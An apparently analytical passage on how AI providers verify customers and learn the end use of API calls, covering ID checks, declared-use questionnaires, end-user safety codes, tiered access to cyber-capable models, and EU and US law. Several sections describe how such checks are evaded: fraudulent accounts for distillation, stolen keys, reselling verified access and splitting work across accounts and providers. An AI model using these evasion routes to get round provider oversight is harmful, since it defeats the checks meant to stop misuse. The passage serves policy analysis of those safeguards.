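When AWS emails customers to ask how they use Bedrock, it is seeking information that call logs don't contain. Providers can also ask before they open an account or unlock a particular model, and they can demand documents to support the answers. This evidence is about the customer rather than the calls, so it stays the same no matter how many calls the customer's software splits a job into.

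### Proof of who the customer is

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check in which one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. The current rules, set out in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, are stricter and let a person verify only one account or organisation. A business may have to give its legal name, address and tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. The checks apply only to certain products and models, and a customer that fails them keeps its existing access.

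When a check succeeds, the provider learns that the company exists and that a real person has put their name on its account. Checks also make linkage easier. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Under a rule of one account per person, getting that many accounts verified would take about 24,000 people or a large supply of convincing forgeries.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar process, in which people photograph a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about concentrating sensitive identity data with such vendors. Customers can't change their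 faces if their images are stolen, whereas they can replace a stolen API key in minutes.

The checks also exclude some honest people. Neither company accepts an expired ID or a digital driving licence. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts ask its staff for help, while OpenAI doesn't allow manual overrides or explain individual decisions.

### What the customer says it will do

OpenAI's business check may also ask about a company's activities or "intended use". According to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants for its less restricted cybersecurity models must also describe their professional use case, say whether the work supports a government, and be willing to answer further questions after they get access. OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse.

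A declaration is more informative when it is harder to fake. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5% of applicants claiming to be security firms are impostors. If 99% of real firms and 95% of impostors write that they test their clients' defences, 4.8% of the applicants who write this are impostors, barely below the original 5%. If 60% of real firms but only 1% of impostors can show a professional accreditation, fewer than one in 1,000 of the applicants who show one are impostors, but 40% of real firms can't show one either.

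*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes compulsory customer checks. It argues that the questions in such checks "filter for candor", because honest firms will tell the truth and criminals will lie. This is a good objection to accepting a customer's word, but a weaker one to asking for documents issued by a third party.

A provider can compare a customer's declared use with its later calls, even if the customer gave no evidence for the declaration. If a company says it will translate restaurant menus and then sends thousands of questions about breaking into networks, the provider has reason to ask for an explanation. A mismatch would be much harder to detect if the company had declared a use as broad as "document analysis".

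Detailed declarations are more useful, but they leave customers with less privacy. The Cato Institute points out that a description of a firm's security work may expose its product plans or its clients' unrepaired flaws. Anyone who broke into a provider that had collected thousands of these descriptions could use them as a list of targets.

### Codes for end users

OpenAI can use the safety identifiers it recommends to see which calls come from the same end user of a customer's product. For visitors who haven't logged in, it accepts a session ID instead.

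Customers have a practical reason to supply these codes. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, cuts off the organisation's access to the model. With codes, OpenAI can block only the person responsible. It may do this for suspicious biology or chemistry requests. It can't currently unblock a code, so a person blocked by mistake could lose access permanently.

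OpenAI can't easily check that each code stands for one person. Someone it has blocked might sign up for the customer's product again with another email address, and OpenAI asks customers to prevent this. The codes don't carry over between its interfaces for text, images and live speech, so one person will look like several unless the customer sends the same code through each. OpenRouter lets organisations register their end users' codes in advance, but registration doesn't attach a code to any request, and deactivating a code doesn't stop the person's requests.

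Sending a scrambled code in place of a user's email address carries a fairly low privacy risk. But a provider with a list of email addresses could scramble each one the same way and look for matches, unless the customer had added its own secret before scrambling. The provider also can't tell from the code what anyone does with the answers.

### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

Providers ask users for the most evidence when a model could do the most damage. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber more widely, to users who passed its highest level of verification.

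Anthropic has since moved towards wider access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that it would expand its vetting programme, and in October the programme gained three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
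| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Authorised break-in tests | Authorised tests of power grids or flight systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, a description of the work, a statement about login security | Also accreditations, certified testers or past reports | Also authority to test such systems |
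| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set; the US government takes part in the review |

Some of this evidence bears directly on end use. In the espionage campaigns that Anthropic uncovered, it couldn't tell from the calls whether the targets had agreed to the activity. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But this is a general promise, and Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approval for each test.

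Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, and its staff must review the results before clients receive them. A company can also apply to offer a defensive product, but only if the product's users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can write their own prompts, which keeps unknown end users from prompting the model directly.

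The programme also helps Anthropic link accounts across cloud platforms. Customers who use Claude through AWS or Google must connect those accounts to a verified Anthropic organisation, and can connect up to ten. Anthropic then knows that the accounts have one owner, which would have been hard to infer from logs held by different companies. Customers on Google's Agent Platform must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

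Vetting supplements monitoring but doesn't replace it. Anthropic normally requires members to accept data retention. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated flags, so only Bedrock customers with an exemption from retention can join. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that OpenAI, too, might limit its more permissive models under zero retention. OpenAI was especially concerned about outside platforms, where it sees less of "the user, the environment, or the purpose of the request".

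Capable newcomers are the most likely to lose out, even though they may have good reasons to want the model. A freelance tester can't apply for Red Team Access, and a small firm without an industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

### After the check

An identity check records only what was true of a customer when it applied. The firm may later change owners or take on a different kind of client while keeping the same registration number. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access for activity that breaks its rules, but only if it sees that activity.

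A verified firm can also let others use its access. Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal, but the calls would still arrive under the verified firm's name, so Anthropic would have to recognise from the traffic or a tip that someone else was using the access.

Providers can do more about stolen credentials. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access permits only API keys that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random point in that week will work for another three and a half days on average. The hacker who used stolen keys for a month would have needed at least five. After that date, Defense Access won't allow API keys at all, and Anthropic recommends a system that lets software prove its identity without a long-lived secret. This makes theft less useful but requires extra engineering from every honest member. An employee who already has access can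 still misuse it.

### Answering for other people's use

A contract gives the provider a right to act on a breach and gives the customer a reason to watch its own users, but the provider has to learn of the breach some other way. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions, 69 of which were in Anthropic's policy. Twenty-six of the policies prohibited false or misleading information. Whether an article breaks that rule can depend on who publishes it and under what name, and the provider may see only the text.

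Klyman found that the policies were hard to enforce and that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Strict enforcement can also shut out researchers and prevent other useful work. Some developers use their policies to keep competitors from using their models, which has little to do with safety.

Making the customer answer for its users at least puts the duty on a company with better evidence. A legal-software firm may keep all 40 of the bidder's documents in one folder under the client's name, while the model provider sees only 40 calls from the software firm. But the firm earns money from that client and might prefer not to look. Anthropic tries to counter this in its cybersecurity programme by requiring a named company officer to sign off on each service a firm offers to clients, although the sign-off doesn't give Anthropic access to the firm's client files.

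### The bidder passes

The company planning the takeover would easily meet these requirements. It is properly registered, and its finance director can prove their identity with a passport. It could truthfully give its intended use as "analysis of financial and legal documents". If the provider required more detail, the company would have to reveal the bid to an outsider, which it has to avoid. Its script has no end users to identify, and none of the 40 calls needs a restricted model. A takeover bid is also lawful, so the company can sign the usage policy in good faith.

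Identity could still help a provider that also had the text. Suppose the provider knew that the customer competed with the company in the documents, and that one in 200 such rivals was preparing a bid. The rate assumed earlier for all customers who send in company documents was one in 10,000. Ten linked, independent calls with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would then raise the probability of a bid to 22%, compared with 0.57% at the earlier rate. Rivals also read each other's filings for ordinary reasons, so the calls might be weaker evidence within this group. And if the bidder used the legal-software firm, the provider would have verified the firm's identity instead of the bidder's.

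### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a company that provides a general-purpose model to find out what each customer does with the model's answers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the company must instead give firms that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. Klyman notes that model companies must also disclose their usage policies but don't have to enforce them under the Act. China's 2023 rules go further and require providers to act against illegal uses.

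The Act places additional duties on providers of the most powerful models, which it says pose "systemic risk". Article 55, in activeMind.legal's copy, requires these providers to assess and reduce such risks, including those that come from use, and to track and report serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a voluntary code of practice asks them to set up processes for tracking and reporting. A provider therefore needs some way to learn about serious incidents and a general idea of how people use its model, but it doesn't need a record of every customer's purpose. According to ComplexDiscovery, the EU's AI Office was due to gain full powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and that year's amendments didn't change the date.

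Businesses that use AI for sensitive decisions, such as screening job applicants, will have to oversee it more closely. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that those deploying a "high-risk" system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and immediately tell the system's provider about a serious incident. That provider may be a software firm that built a recruitment tool on Claude or GPT. The report then goes to the software firm, and Article 26 doesn't require anyone to pass it on to Anthropic or OpenAI.

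These duties don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. A confidential memo about a competitor would presumably not count as high-risk even then.

### What American law asks

US AI law creates no general duty to know the end use of API calls either. Tam, in *United States*, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and lists several state laws that bind developers. California has required large ones to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028. A developer can comply with duties like these without asking what an ordinary customer's project is for. (The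 duty to report child sexual abuse material is separate, and concerns what a provider finds.)

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would put most duties on companies that train the largest models and the lightest duties on companies that only use other companies' tools. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the bill had not yet had a committee hearing.

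The government has sometimes restricted who may use a model. Export controls led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but they lasted only until the end of that month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

An earlier Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have required companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify their foreign customers. It also covered resellers and anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. Its identification rules would mainly have established who the customers were, which only partly helps a provider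 learn what they were doing.

The Cato Institute warns against extending such rules to ordinary AI use. It says that in one year, US bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax service, or about one per 100,000 reports. This ratio understates the reports' usefulness because other agencies use them too. The Cato Institute does accept identity checks for early access to the most capable models, similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI already require for their cybersecurity programmes.

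Its other comparison, with cash deposits, fits API calls closely. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. People began splitting deposits to avoid these reports, so Congress made it a crime to split them for that purpose. Dividing AI work among accounts and providers takes less effort and is harder to spot. A similar ban would also be much harder to apply, because developers divide AI work every day to save money, while honest people seldom have a reason to split a cash deposit.
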